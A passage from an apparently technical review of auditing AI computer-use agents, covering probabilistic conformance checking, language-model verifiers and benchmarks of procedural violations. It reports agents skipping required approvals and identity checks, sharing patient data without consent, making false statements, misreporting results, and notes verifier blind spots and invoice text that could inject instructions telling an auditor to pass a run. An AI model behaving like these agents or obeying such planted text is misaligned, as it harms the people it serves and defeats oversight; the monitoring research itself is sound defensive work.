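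The method also found wide bounds in records from an Italian hospital's intensive care unit. For one patient, the log gave the date of triage but not the time. The cost was 0 at best and 2 at worst, with triage after the patient had left. Another patient's record had four events without times, and the bounds were 0 and 6. Staff knew that radiology took place between triage and dismissal, so the researchers could narrow the possible times. But an auditor who used the rule that approval comes before payment to narrow the time of an approval would be assuming what the audit is supposed to test.

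### Probabilities of whole runs

Bounds give an unlikely reading the same weight as a likely one. In *Probability Estimation of Uncertain Process Trace Realizations*, Pegoraro, Bakullari and colleagues (2021) calculate the probability of each reading. For a given order of events, they multiply the probabilities of the labels. If several orders are possible, they weight each order's result by the probability of that order and add up the weighted results. The expected cost is the sum of each reading's cost times its probability.

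In their example, a bank has investigated a disputed card payment. The outcome is either true fraud (probability 0.7) or "friendly fraud" (0.3), where the cardholder made the purchase and then disputed it. The bank should refund the customer only for true fraud. The log also contains a refund that may not have happened. With no evidence either way, the method gives the refund a default probability of 0.5, so the probability that the bank refunded a friendly fraud is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. An auditor should replace the default by checking whether the money left the account.

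When a run has too many possible readings to check them all, a program can check some and estimate conformance for the rest. *Partial Order Resolution of Event Logs for Process Conformance Checking* (2020) does this for events whose order is uncertain. If the checked readings have a total probability of 0.80 and the expected conformance of the others is 0.70, the others contribute 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14 to the run's expected conformance. When checking for a required approval, it is safer to count the whole unchecked 0.20 as a possible violation.

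Lepsien and colleagues instead find the K most likely readings. Their algorithm starts with the most likely label for every event and repeatedly makes the single change that lowers the probability least. Its running time grows in proportion to K and to the number of events, but the share of the total probability that the K readings cover falls exponentially as the log gets longer. For simulated logs of 50 events, 15 of them with three possible labels, the 10,000 most likely readings covered only about 53% of the probability. An auditor should therefore rank the readings of each invoice separately rather than those of a whole month's log.

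### Alignment with a stochastic synchronous product

Bogdanov, Cohen and Gal (2022), in *Conformance Checking Over Stochastically Known Logs*, put the probabilities into the alignment itself. Their stochastic trace model is a Petri net with one transition for each possible label of an event, and each transition has that label's probability. They combine it with the workflow net into a stochastic synchronous product. Log moves and model moves cost 1, as usual, but a synchronous move on a label with probability p costs

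1 − e^(1 − 1/p)

This is 0 for a certain label and approaches 1 as p approaches 0. A shortest-path search then finds the cheapest alignment.

For the invoice, matching the third event to C costs 0.35. Treating it as a comment costs 2, so the search selects C. The table shows what happens if the labeller is more or less sure:

| Probability of C | Cost that the search returns | Expected cost over both readings |
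|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.98 |

The search selects C in every row because a synchronous move never costs more than 1 and the alternative always costs 2. Even in the last row, where the approval is almost certainly missing, the alignment does not show it as missing.

The cost also combines uncertainty about the labels with deviation from the workflow. A run that follows the workflow perfectly but has 20 labels, each with probability 0.95, has a cost of 1.03. That is higher than the cost of 1 for a run that is missing an approval and has no uncertain labels. An auditor who looked only at the totals would therefore investigate the compliant run first.

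Bogdanov and colleagues tested the method on records of loan applications and purchase orders. They discovered a model from 15 cases and made the other 85 uncertain by adding one to three random labels to events. The original label kept a probability of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.95. As that probability approached 1, the alignment cost approached that of an ordinary alignment. When they made more events uncertain, the cost rose, but the lower bound from the set-based method fell because the search had more possible labels from which to find a reading that fit. An audit that reported only the lower bound would therefore make compliance look better if its labeller got worse.

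### The bias towards conformity

Zheng, Papapanagiotou and Fleuriot (2022), in *Alignment-based conformance checking over probabilistic events*, criticise Bogdanov and colleagues' approach for accepting any label that fits the model, however unlikely, and so losing real deviations. Their own method, ProbCost, has a setting ε between 0 and 1 that controls how far the search trusts the log over the model. The costs are:

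- **Synchronous move:** −log p
- **Log move:** −log p − log ε
- **Model move:** −log ε

Suppose the third event is C with probability x and a comment with probability 1 − x. The search selects C if

x / (1 − x) > ε²

With ε = 0.25, ProbCost reports an approval as present even if its probability is only 6%. With ε close to 1, it requires a probability of almost 50%, and no setting requires more. A threshold this low may be reasonable for monitoring whether an elderly person is drinking enough, one of the paper's examples, but a company that wants 95% confidence in an approval needs another method.

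In tests on three datasets, ProbCost balanced missed deviations and false alarms better than either alternative. The version that accepted almost any fitting label missed the most deviations, and ordinary alignment of the most likely labels raised the most false alarms. But the researchers defined a deviation by a cut-off on the label probabilities and set ε to match it, so the result is weak evidence that the method would find real violations.

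Using the workflow to correct labels makes more sense for recognising activities than for auditing them. In *Process-aware Human Activity Recognition*, Zheng, Papapanagiotou and colleagues (2024) apply ProbCost to videos of people eating and choose the ε that gives the highest accuracy. Accuracy is a poor target in an audit. If 99 of 100 large invoices have an approval, a labeller that always answers "approved" is 99% accurate but never finds a violation. Trace recovery, which returns a single corrected sequence, has the same problem. *DDTR* (2025) presents a recovery method that was more accurate than an earlier one in every test, but a more accurate sequence can still contain an approval that nobody gave.

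The bias can also arise before the comparison, during labelling. If a vision-language model has the approved workflow in its prompt, it may label an ambiguous screen as C because C should come next. The prompt should therefore list the activities but not their required order. The audit can then add up the probabilities of all readings that break a rule, rather than use a search to pick one reading.

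### Calibration and correlated errors

All these calculations depend on the labeller's probabilities. A labeller is calibrated if the labels it gives a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. An auditor can test this by having people check a sample. If only 110 of 200 approvals labelled with a probability of 0.7 are real, the probability should be 0.55, and the expected cost for the invoice rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The auditor should test approvals separately, because good calibration on common clicks can hide poor calibration on rare approvals.

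Calibration can also fail when the agent changes. Suppose half of the ambiguous lines in the test sample were approvals, and a line like the one on this invoice has a 0.7 probability of being an approval. If a new version of the agent obtains an approval in only a fifth of such cases, the probability for the same line falls to 0.37.

Labelling errors are rarely independent. If the accounting program gets a new approval dialog that the labeller cannot read, the labeller will probably make the same mistake on every invoice. If 100 invoices each have a 0.3 probability of lacking approval, the expected number of violations is 30. The real number will probably be between 21 and 39 if the errors are independent, but it could be 0 or 100 if all the labels depend on one unfamiliar dialog. In the second case, a person may be able to settle all the labels by checking a few invoices.

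### Missing events and uncertain cases

Label probabilities cover only events that the log contains. If the approval, C, appeared and vanished between two screenshots, the log reads A, B, D, E, and every label may be certain. Both bounds are then 1, although the approval happened. If the recorder logged a gap there, the auditor can add an indeterminate C, which widens the bounds to 0 and 1. *Conformance Checking with Uncertainty via SMT (Extended Version)* (2022) allows each event to have its own probability of having happened, as well as label probabilities. The auditor needs evidence of a gap before adding a possible approval, because if every run had one, no approval could be found certainly missing.

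When the invoice number is uncertain, checking each invoice separately can miss a violation. Suppose an agent pays invoices 2051 and 2052, both above €10,000, and the log contains one approval that could belong to either. Each invoice has a best cost of 0 when checked separately, because the approval could be for that invoice, so neither is a certain violation. But one of the two payments must lack an approval. To detect this, the auditor has to consider both invoices together, which the set-based method does not yet do.

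### When to refer a case to a person

At 95% accuracy per label, almost two thirds of 20-label runs contain an error, so a company cannot have a person review every doubtful run. Expected cost is a poor way to choose which runs to review, because a run in which the agent certainly looked at the purchase order twice has an expected cost of 1, while the invoice run with a 30% chance of a missing approval has only 0.6. A better measure is q, the probability that the run broke a rule that no run may break.

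If no reading breaks such a rule, the audit can pass the run. If every reading breaks one, it should flag the run. In between, a review is worth its cost when

q × L > c

where L is the average loss from missing a violation and c is the cost of a review. If a review costs €5 and a missed violation costs €250 on average, the company should refer any run with q above 0.02. The invoice, at 0.3, is far above that. The threshold should be lower if the labeller's calibration is doubtful, and people should also review a random sample of passed runs, since a confident labelling error can make q close to 0.

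The reviewer can check the uncertain event without watching the whole run. For A, B, ?, D, E, the screenshots around the third event and the server's approval record should be enough. If they do not show whether the approval happened, the report should list it as unresolved, with its probability, and not count the run as passed.

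## Language models as auditors

A company could give a language model the approved workflow, the agent's screenshots and the list of its actions, and ask whether the agent followed the procedure. The company wouldn't need an event log, a process model or an alignment, and nobody would have to name the activities first. The model could also consider whether the agent looked at the purchase order before ticking "matched", which a log of activities can't show. But most tests of such auditors have measured how well they judge whether the agent completed its task, which is easier.

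### Judging the final screen

In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) gave five vision-language models a task description and the last screenshot of an agent's run. Each model output "done" or "not done" and a probability that the task was done. The researchers compared these outputs with the official results of three benchmarks for desktop agents.

| Auditor | Accuracy, macOSWorld | Accuracy, Windows Agent Arena | Accuracy, OSWorld | Brier score, best to worst |
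|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.058–0.091 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.063–0.099 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.105–0.167 |
| InternVL-2-8B | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.097–0.142 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.112–0.159 |

The Brier score measures calibration. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the task was done and 0 if it was not. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

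GPT-4o misjudged 29% of the Windows tasks, yet its Brier score there was only 0.091. If it answered "done" whenever its probability was above 0.5, each wrong verdict had a squared error of at least 0.25, so the errors contributed at least 0.29 × 0.25 = 0.073 to the score. GPT-4o must therefore have given probabilities close to 50% in most of the cases it got wrong. An auditor could refer cases with probabilities near 50% to a person.

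The researchers also measured how often the models agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two auditors agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters because two auditors who each flag a random 10% of runs would agree on about 82% of them. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.76 on macOSWorld and 0.66 on Windows Agent Arena. Sumyk and Kosovan attribute much of the disagreement to facts that a final screenshot does not show, and suggest treating disagreement as a sign that the auditor needs more evidence.

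All five models are old, and current ones would probably score higher. But Sumyk and Kosovan note that their test covered only task completion, not safety or compliance with a policy. Even an auditor with perfect accuracy on this test would answer "done" for the €14,000 invoice that the agent paid without a second approval.

A judge that sees the whole run can do more. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals. People labeled every step of an agent's attempt at each task, and the 67,264 labels recorded which subgoal the step served, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The researchers then sent each run to a model in a single request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots.

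| Question about a step | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it serve? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Does it make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

The scores are F1 percentages, averaged over the possible labels. The model came close to human performance at identifying what the agent was working on and whether it finished, the two questions that matter most for an event log. It was much worse at recognising that a step was impossible, and more reasoning did not help. It labelled 9.7% of the steps infeasible with no reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning, while people labelled 15.3% infeasible. An auditor needs to judge whether a step was possible when, for example, an agent reports that it could not request an approval because the form was unavailable.

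### How the Universal Verifier works

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a more elaborate judge for web tasks, the Universal Verifier. It scores how well the agent worked separately from whether the user got what they wanted. Its central tool is a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. It works in ten steps:

1. Write the rubric from the task description, without seeing the run.
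2. Rate how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion.
3. Select the most relevant screenshots for each criterion.
4. Extract the evidence from those screenshots.
5. Drop any conditional criterion whose condition does not hold.
6. Check the rubric's assumptions against the screenshots.
7. Rescore every criterion, trusting the screenshots over the agent's claims.
8. Search for side effects that the user did not request, and deduct points for them.
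9. Decide separately whether the user's goal was met.
10. Locate and classify each failure.

When an early version wrote and scored the rubric in a single request, the model tailored the criteria to what the agent could satisfy. The order of the first steps corrects this mistake.

Selecting screenshots for each criterion means the model doesn't have to search a long run for one detail. The verifier also scores the agent's text actions alone before scoring them with the screenshots, because a model that can see the screen may fill in evidence for a claim the agent had no basis for. In one case, the verifier caught an agent reporting that an image-captioning system had improved a score by 6.2% when the page on the agent's screen showed 2.8%.

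The search for side effects covers actions that nobody thought to put in a rubric. One agent was supposed to compare two shops' delivery times for a car part but also put the part in a shopping cart. The same search could find an agent that changed a supplier's bank details while paying an invoice.

The process score is the points earned divided by the points available from the criteria that apply. In the tests, a score of 0.8 or more counted as a success. An agent that meets a login wall and reports it clearly can get full marks for process even though it fails on outcome. Scoring the two separately is useful in an audit, because an agent that stops when nobody will approve the payment has followed the procedure, even though the invoice remains unpaid.

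### How often it agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier's judgments with those of humans on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. In-house experts labelled the internal set, and annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled the other.

In the paper's error rates, "positive" means a successful run. A false positive is therefore a bad run that the verifier passed, which in an audit is a missed violation. A false negative is a good run that the verifier rejected, which is a false alarm. The table restates the process results in these audit terms, with human labels as the reference.

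| | Internal set | Browserbase set |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 140 | 106 |
| Kappa with people | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Bad runs that the verifier passed (missed violations) | 4% | 20% |
| Good runs that it failed (false alarms) | 24% | 29% |

Two people who judged the same Browserbase runs agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.36 to 0.45, depending on how they recorded their judgments. The verifier agreed with people about as well, at 0.43. This is a weak standard, because the people disagreed on more than a quarter of the runs. They had to decide whether an agent had worked well, which is partly subjective. People should find it easier to agree on whether a second person approved a payment before the agent made it.

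The Browserbase annotators judged each run before and after seeing the verifier's reasoning. Their agreement with the verifier on outcomes rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63. Of the 34 outcome judgments that changed, 31 went from success to failure. One annotator admitted filling gaps in the evidence with background knowledge that was only likely to be true. The verifier found failures that people had missed, but a well-written explanation can also persuade a reviewer who should have disagreed. A company that wants independent human checks should collect the human verdict before showing reviewers the verifier's reasoning.

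The internal results are also based on few bad runs. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 34 bad runs, so each run changes the rate of missed violations by about three percentage points.

The choice of model also affects the verdicts. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 passed 3% of the bad runs when it both wrote and scored the rubrics. The newer GPT-5.4 passed 26%, although it raised fewer false alarms. An auditor should therefore treat a new version of the judge as a change in the audit method and repeat the tests on runs with known verdicts.

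### Why a task rubric is not an approved workflow

When models write rubrics, they often add requirements that nobody asked for. Rosset and colleagues call these "phantom criteria". In one example, the task was to find a live music event in Nashville and some songs by its performers. An earlier rubric also required the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those three criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. In an audit, phantom criteria cause false alarms.

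To fix this, the researchers told the model to include in its rubric only what the task requires. That works for a web search, but it can remove a company's own rules from the audit. The assignment "pay this invoice" doesn't mention a second approval, even if the company requires one. A rubric that follows the assignment strictly will omit the approval, and an agent that skips it will lose no points.

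Adding the approval to the rubric is not enough, because of the way the points add up. Suppose the criteria for a €14,000 invoice are worth these amounts:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| A: open the invoice | 1 |
| B: match it to the purchase order | 2 |
| C: obtain a second approval | 2 |
| D: post the payment | 4 |
| E: file the record | 1 |

An agent that performs A, B, D, E earns 8 of the 10 points, so it passes with a score of 0.8. The run A, D, B, E gets the same score because no criterion concerns the order. The verifier is designed to score each criterion independently so that the agent doesn't lose points repeatedly for one early mistake. This is fair to the agent, but many workflow rules are about how one step depends on another.

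The way the verifier selects screenshots can also hide steps done in the wrong order. When two screenshots are equally relevant to a criterion, the verifier selects the later one, which is sensible for finding the final state of a shopping cart. But if the second approval arrives an hour after the payment, the late screenshot is excellent evidence for "second approval obtained", and the agent gets the points even though it paid before the approval.

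An auditor could keep most of the ten steps and replace the rubric. The criteria would come from the rules that the head of accounts payable has approved, such as "a second person approved the invoice before the payment". Each mandatory rule would be pass or fail, so good work elsewhere could not make up for a failure. The €10,000 limit could be a conditional criterion, but then a model that misreads €14,000 as €1,400 would drop the approval criterion from the rubric. The report should therefore list every criterion that the model dropped, with the amount it relied on.

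### Rules taken from the agent's own instructions

*Willful Disobedience* presents AgentPex, a system that uses a language model to extract the rules stated explicitly in an agent's instructions and tool descriptions. For an airline's customer service agent, it found 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order or combination of its actions. In further requests, a model checks the agent's run against each group of rules and gives a score from 0 to 100. The overall score can't exceed the lowest score on the most important checks, so high scores on other checks can't make up for a serious failure.

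The researchers applied AgentPex to 424 runs of three agents in telecom, retail and airline customer service. The runs were recorded as messages and tool calls, not screenshots. One agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, achieved a perfect outcome in 58 runs, but AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%).

Many of these violations were arguably trivial. Of the 723 recorded instances, 449 broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, an error that doesn't lose anyone money or a booking. The paper appears to report this error in 128 of Claude's 140 runs, which leaves 12 without it. Ten of those 12 must be the perfect-outcome runs with no violations, so at least 46 of the 48 perfect-outcome runs with violations would contain this error. The 83% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a successful agent does something its employer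 would care about.

The objection doesn't apply to everything AgentPex found. The agent o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times before changing a customer's account. An outcome test could pass such a run if the customer was genuine. AgentPex also recorded 30 cases in which Claude did not check the result of a change it had made. But some of these may be based on invented criteria. In the paper's airline example, the requirement to look up the bookings again after cancelling them came from a plan the model had predicted for the task. The agent broke no rule unless the airline's policy also requires that step.

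People checked 13 of the flags on messages and found no false alarms. They also checked ten extracted rules against the instructions and found that nine were accurate and one lacked the condition under which it applied. Such an omission can cause false alarms. For example, if the rule "obtain a second approval above €10,000" lost its threshold, the audit would flag every small invoice without a second approval. The agent's instructions may also differ from the approved workflow. If the developer forgot to mention the second approval, AgentPex has no rule to extract, so the agent won't seek the approval and the audit won't check for it.

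Results vary widely in other tests too, even when the model is given the rules. In *PROBE* (2026), a model judged whether tool-using agents had broken four policies. Human annotators disagreed on only one case, so the policies were clear enough. In the 207 cases on which they agreed, the annotators found violations in 42 and the model found them in 159. The model raised 121 false alarms and missed four violations.

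*ClawTrack* (2026) reports a much better result. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 turns of agents' work on four aspects of process, and its scores agreed with those of three experts at a kappa of 0.851. The model and the experts used the same detailed, task-specific rubrics. Specific criteria probably helped, but the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Scoring one turn is also easier than finding a missing step in a long run.

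### Auditors that inspect the machine

Screenshots don't always show what an agent changed, so some auditors examine the computer after the run. For example, the verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* ran commands to check the "Do Not Disturb" setting.

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides this work between two models. The Judge lists what must be true if the task succeeded and marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If the screenshots cannot settle an item, the Probe looks for the answer on the live machine. The Judge then updates its list and either gives a verdict or asks for another inspection, up to a limit of two.

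The Judge's choice of what to inspect can affect whether a check succeeds and how many steps it takes. In a check that a setting called Presenter Console was off, one Judge's request named only the setting, and the Probe stopped after nine steps without an answer. The trained Judge's request also named the menu containing the setting, and the Probe needed two steps. For a task that required notes on every slide, the trained Judge looked for one slide without notes instead of comparing all the slides.

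The trained Judge's agreement with OSWorld's own checks rose from 74% without inspections to 82% with them. The Judge has only 4 billion parameters, but it averaged 74% across desktop, mobile and web tasks, while most of the untrained judges, including GPT-5.4, averaged 68% to 70%. On desktop tasks alone, GPT-5.4 was almost as good. All these figures are for judging whether a task was completed, not whether the agent followed a workflow.

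Inspection can change the evidence. Opening a file may update its access time, and closing a dialog may discard unsaved work. Wang, Lu and colleagues gave each verifier a fresh copy of the final state by replaying the agent's recorded actions, and used only runs that ended the same way six times out of six. A company can't replay a run that paid a €14,000 invoice without paying it again, but it can save a copy of the agent's virtual machine when the run ends and inspect the copy. For the accounting server, the auditor should have an account that can read records but not change them, since an auditor with an approver's rights could create the approval it was looking for. *Agentic Reward Modeling* adds that the auditor can repeat read-only checks on the same machine without resetting it.

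The second system, *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), checks for harm that an agent causes while doing an ordinary task. It uses one request to a language model to write a rubric of possible harms, and another to investigate them with commands, mouse clicks and old screenshots. The model that writes the rubric is given the task, the first screenshot and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning, because that reasoning can be wrong about whether the agent acted safely or finished the task.

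In one test, the screenshots showed a command that changed file permissions but not which files it affected. SCOUT inspected the machine and found that the agent had made hidden credential files readable by every user. In another test, the agent was only supposed to add recipients to an email, but SCOUT found a "Sending" dialog still open on the screen.

The table compares SCOUT with three other verifiers that also used GPT-5.6 Terra. The unsafe F1 is the F1 score for detecting unsafe runs.

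| Verifier | Unsafe F1, AutoElicit-Bench | Accuracy, OS-Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the last screenshot | 11.1% | 26.4% |
| Sees all screenshots | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| Inspects the machine, but has no separate rubric stage | 29.4% | 39.2% |
| SCOUT | 75.4% | 76.4% |

The third row shows that access to the machine was not enough. The verifier in that row, which the researchers adapted from a test of task completion, could investigate, but its reasoning often did not cover what might have gone wrong. When SCOUT wrote its rubric and investigated in a single request, its F1 fell to 53.1%, and it used 204 tokens of reasoning on the rubric instead of 1,642.

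The OS-Blind figures are weaker evidence than the F1 scores. OS-Blind's tasks are impossible to complete safely, so a verifier that flagged every run would score well. Each verifier that inspects the machine also judged new runs rather than the same recordings. SCOUT was weakest on system sabotage, where it relied too much on the visible result and too little on what the agent was trying to do.

The Universal Verifier generates its rubric without access to the run, while SCOUT's model is given the agent's actions first. The first approach suits checking the approved rules, which should be fixed in advance so that nobody can adjust them to fit the agent's behaviour. The second suits searching for unforeseen harm, which has to start from what the agent did. An audit needs both, because a search for harm may miss an agent that pays the right supplier without a second approval.

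### Model judgment and formal checking

A language model may give different verdicts on the same event log and rules, whereas a formal check always gives the same result. Rosset and colleagues ran the Universal Verifier several times with identical prompts, and its agreement with people on outcomes ranged from a kappa of 0.64 to 0.71 because the model wrote slightly different rubrics each time. Their system can repeat the last scoring steps and take the median score or the majority verdict. This reduces random variation but won't correct a mistake the model makes every time. The evaluation of AgentPex did not test repeated verdicts.

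The two methods also produce different kinds of explanation. A rule checker can report that the payment at 10:05 broke "D only after C", and anyone can verify this from the log. A model can explain why two figures on a screen do not match, which a rule checker cannot do. But that explanation is also generated text, and it may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. The auditor should require the model to cite a screenshot number for every claim, and should open the screenshots cited for any serious finding.

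Formal checks and model auditors can agree on most runs largely by chance. Elkoussy and Perez compared a formal score for whether an agent's answer was grounded in evidence with a model's verdict on whether the record supported every claim. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. But the formal score accepted only 20.9% of the answers and the model 6.4%, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, and the kappa was only 0.09. The disagreements don't show which method was wrong, since an agent can look up a file and then misreport it.

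A program is usually more reliable than a language model for checking facts that software can look up. In *OpenComputer* (2026), checkers written for particular tasks matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 computer-use runs, while a model working from the action record and screenshots matched them on 95. The screenshots often showed only part of a terminal window, so the model had to infer the rest.

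Having a language model judge a run is cheap compared with a person's time. AgentPex needed about nine requests, 139 seconds and 2 cents per run. Judging a run in OSWorld-Pro cost about 82 cents with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning and 5 cents with Luna, the smallest model in the family. The Universal Verifier made 65 requests for a typical run with 47 screenshots. Comparing a short event log with a workflow takes almost no computing time, but writing the workflow model and naming the activities takes work. If a vision-language model names the activities, this formal comparison also costs money for each run.

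Misleading text on the screen is a more serious concern. If a supplier's invoice contains the words "second approval already granted", a model that reads the screenshots may accept them as evidence. The invoice could also contain instructions for the auditor to pass the run. Removing the agent's reasoning, as SCOUT does, protects the rubric from the agent's claims but not from text on the screen. Trusting screenshots over the agent, as the Universal Verifier does, could make this attack easier, because the false statement is in the screenshot.

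Text in the invoice cannot change the rule, because a formal checker never reads the invoice, but it can still mislead the model that labels the activities. A false C in the log will satisfy the rule as well as a real one. The auditor should therefore accept an approval only from a record that the supplier cannot write to, such as the accounting server's approval record.

### Combining the two

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) combines a language model with a program that checks rules written in temporal logic. At each step, the language model determines which relevant statements are true, such as "the agent posted a payment". The program then rewrites each rule into what the rest of the run must satisfy. For example, suppose a rule says that whenever the agent opens an invoice, it must eventually file the record. Opening an invoice adds a requirement to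 file the record, and filing it removes that requirement. If a rule becomes impossible to satisfy, the program can report the step at which this happened.

In their tests, this combination detected violations better than models that judged the whole record, and even small labelling models matched or beat the strongest models working alone. The whole-record judges became less accurate as related events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. For example, an approval and a payment with forty other invoices between them would be hard for such a judge to check, but no harder for the program than two adjacent steps.

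*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* concludes that the value of formal checking depends as much on what the trace contains as on what the rule language can express. For example, if the trace does not identify the approver, no formula can establish that a different person approved the payment.

For the invoice procedure, a combined audit could divide the questions like this:

| Question | Who or what answers it |
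|---|---|
| Which activity does this group of clicks represent? | A vision-language model, choosing from a fixed list that includes "other" and "unclear" |
| Was the amount above €10,000? | A program, using the amount on the invoice |
| Did a different person approve it, and when? | A program, using the accounting server's records |
| Did the payment come after the matching and the approval? | A rule checker |
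| Did the agent compare the invoice with the purchase order? | A vision-language model, citing screenshots |
| Did the agent do anything that the workflow does not mention? | A language model, with a person reviewing what it finds |

On the run A, D, B, E, the rule checker would report both faults without an overall verdict from a model. The model would judge whether the agent made a real comparison during the late matching or just ticked a box.

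A second model can help decide which of the remaining answers a person should check. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently diagnosed 150 runs and disagreed on the verdict or its category in 74. People reviewed all 74, plus a sample of 30 runs on which the models agreed. The sample is necessary because two models can make the same mistake. Reviewing disagreements on half the runs would leave people little time for other work, so a company should ask the models narrow questions, such as whether the purchase order was open before the agent ticked "matched".

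The open-ended search should not decide whether a run passes. If a model reports that the agent changed a supplier's bank details, a person should check the screenshots and the server's record. If the change is real and no rule covers it, the head of accounts payable can decide whether to add one. If the rule is added, the rule checker can apply it to every later run.

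## What an audit verdict establishes

An audit either passes a run or flags it. How far a company can trust that verdict depends on the audit's error rates and on how often the company's agents break the procedure. If violations are rare, most flags can be false alarms even when the audit catches nearly every violation.

### Right results by the wrong procedure

The figures in *BABA-Bench*, published in November 2026, are especially useful because a program, not a language model, checked each action when the agent took it. Its 47 simulated cases come from the real work of patient advocates, who help people get the care a clinician has recommended. For example, an agent ordering a walker has to find out which insurance plan pays, get a prescription and place the order, all with the patient's permission.

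Fourteen models attempted each case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. The 254 rule-breaking runs, 28% of the 921 that reached every required outcome, contained three kinds of breach:

| Kind of breach | Runs, out of 254 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing permission | 164 | Sharing a patient's information without consent |
| Missing evidence | 126 | Acting on a fact before confirming it |
| Prohibited action | 88 | Making a false statement on a consent form |

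The numbers add up to more than 254 because some runs contained more than one kind of breach.

How often successful runs broke a rule depended heavily on the task, and also on the model. Among runs that reached every required outcome, 11% broke a rule in the easiest group of cases and 45% in the hardest. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes most often, but 36% of its successful runs broke a rule, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

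The 28% figure may be too high for an agent that pays invoices. When two models were given a verified route through each case, the share of runs that reached every outcome without a breach rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. An agent with a five-step invoice procedure in its instructions is in a similar position. General guidance seems to help less. Agents that had read a guide on consent still broke a permission rule in 29% of runs, compared with 39% for agents that had not.

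The figure could also be too low, because the program did not grade 134 conduct rules that required someone to judge the transcript. There is no human baseline, so nobody knows how often experienced advocates would break the same rules.

Cao and colleagues found a wider range in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on airline and retail requests, and between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of request. To avoid being counted as corrupt, a run had to pass six checks, several of which concerned what the agent told the customer, such as whether it described the airline's policy correctly. In the airline tasks, actions that broke the policy made up only 24% to 35% of each model's violations. Many of the other violations would not show up in an event log as a skipped or misplaced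 step.

A language model judged those runs. The researchers checked all 131 airline successes that it had marked as corrupt and confirmed about 94% to 95% for each model. This is good evidence that few of these flags were false alarms. It does not show how many violations the judge missed, because these cases all came from runs it had flagged.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, looked specifically at the order of steps. Their system, PolicyGuide, turns a company's policy into a workflow graph. During a conversation, a language model tracks which steps the agent has completed and gives it the next one. Two of the researchers separately wrote checks for telecom support tasks, such as whether the agent diagnosed a fault before trying to fix it, and then agreed on a final version. They applied the checks to 160 runs of each system. The run counts in the table are calculated from their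 published percentages.

| System | Right outcome | Right outcome and every check met | Share of all 160 runs | Individual checks met in runs with the right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 79 | 28 | 17.5% | 86.4% |
| Agent with a guard on changes to accounts | 88 | 21 | 13.1% | 85.7% |
| Agent with PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 | 56.2% | 94.5% |

The agent working alone met 86.4% of the individual checks, but only 35% of its successful runs met all of them. Reporting 86.4% as the compliance rate would be very misleading. The guard in the second row checks an action only when the agent tries to change an account, which can be too late to make up for a diagnosis the agent skipped earlier.

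All these agents called tools or exchanged messages rather than operating software through screenshots and clicks, so their violation rates may not carry over to computer-use agents. An accounting program might grey out "Post payment" until somebody approves the invoice, which would prevent a violation that a tool-calling agent could commit. But a computer-use agent can click the wrong button or misread an amount.

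The closest evidence comes from web-browsing agents. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tested three of them on 375 tasks with 3,057 policies in total. On average, the agents broke at least one policy in more than a third of the tasks they completed. These are older agents, however, and many of the policies are separate constraints, not steps in a workflow.

### What one verdict is worth

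Suppose a company audits 1,000 runs that all reached the right result, and 28% of them broke the procedure. Suppose also that its verifier misses 20% of violations and flags 29% of good runs, as the Universal Verifier did on one set of web tasks. On average, the verdicts would be:

| | Broke the procedure | Followed the procedure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 224 | 209 | 433 |
| Passed | 56 | 511 | 567 |
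| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

About 52% of the flagged runs are true violations, so a flagged run is only slightly more likely than not to be a violation. About 10% of the passed runs are violations too.

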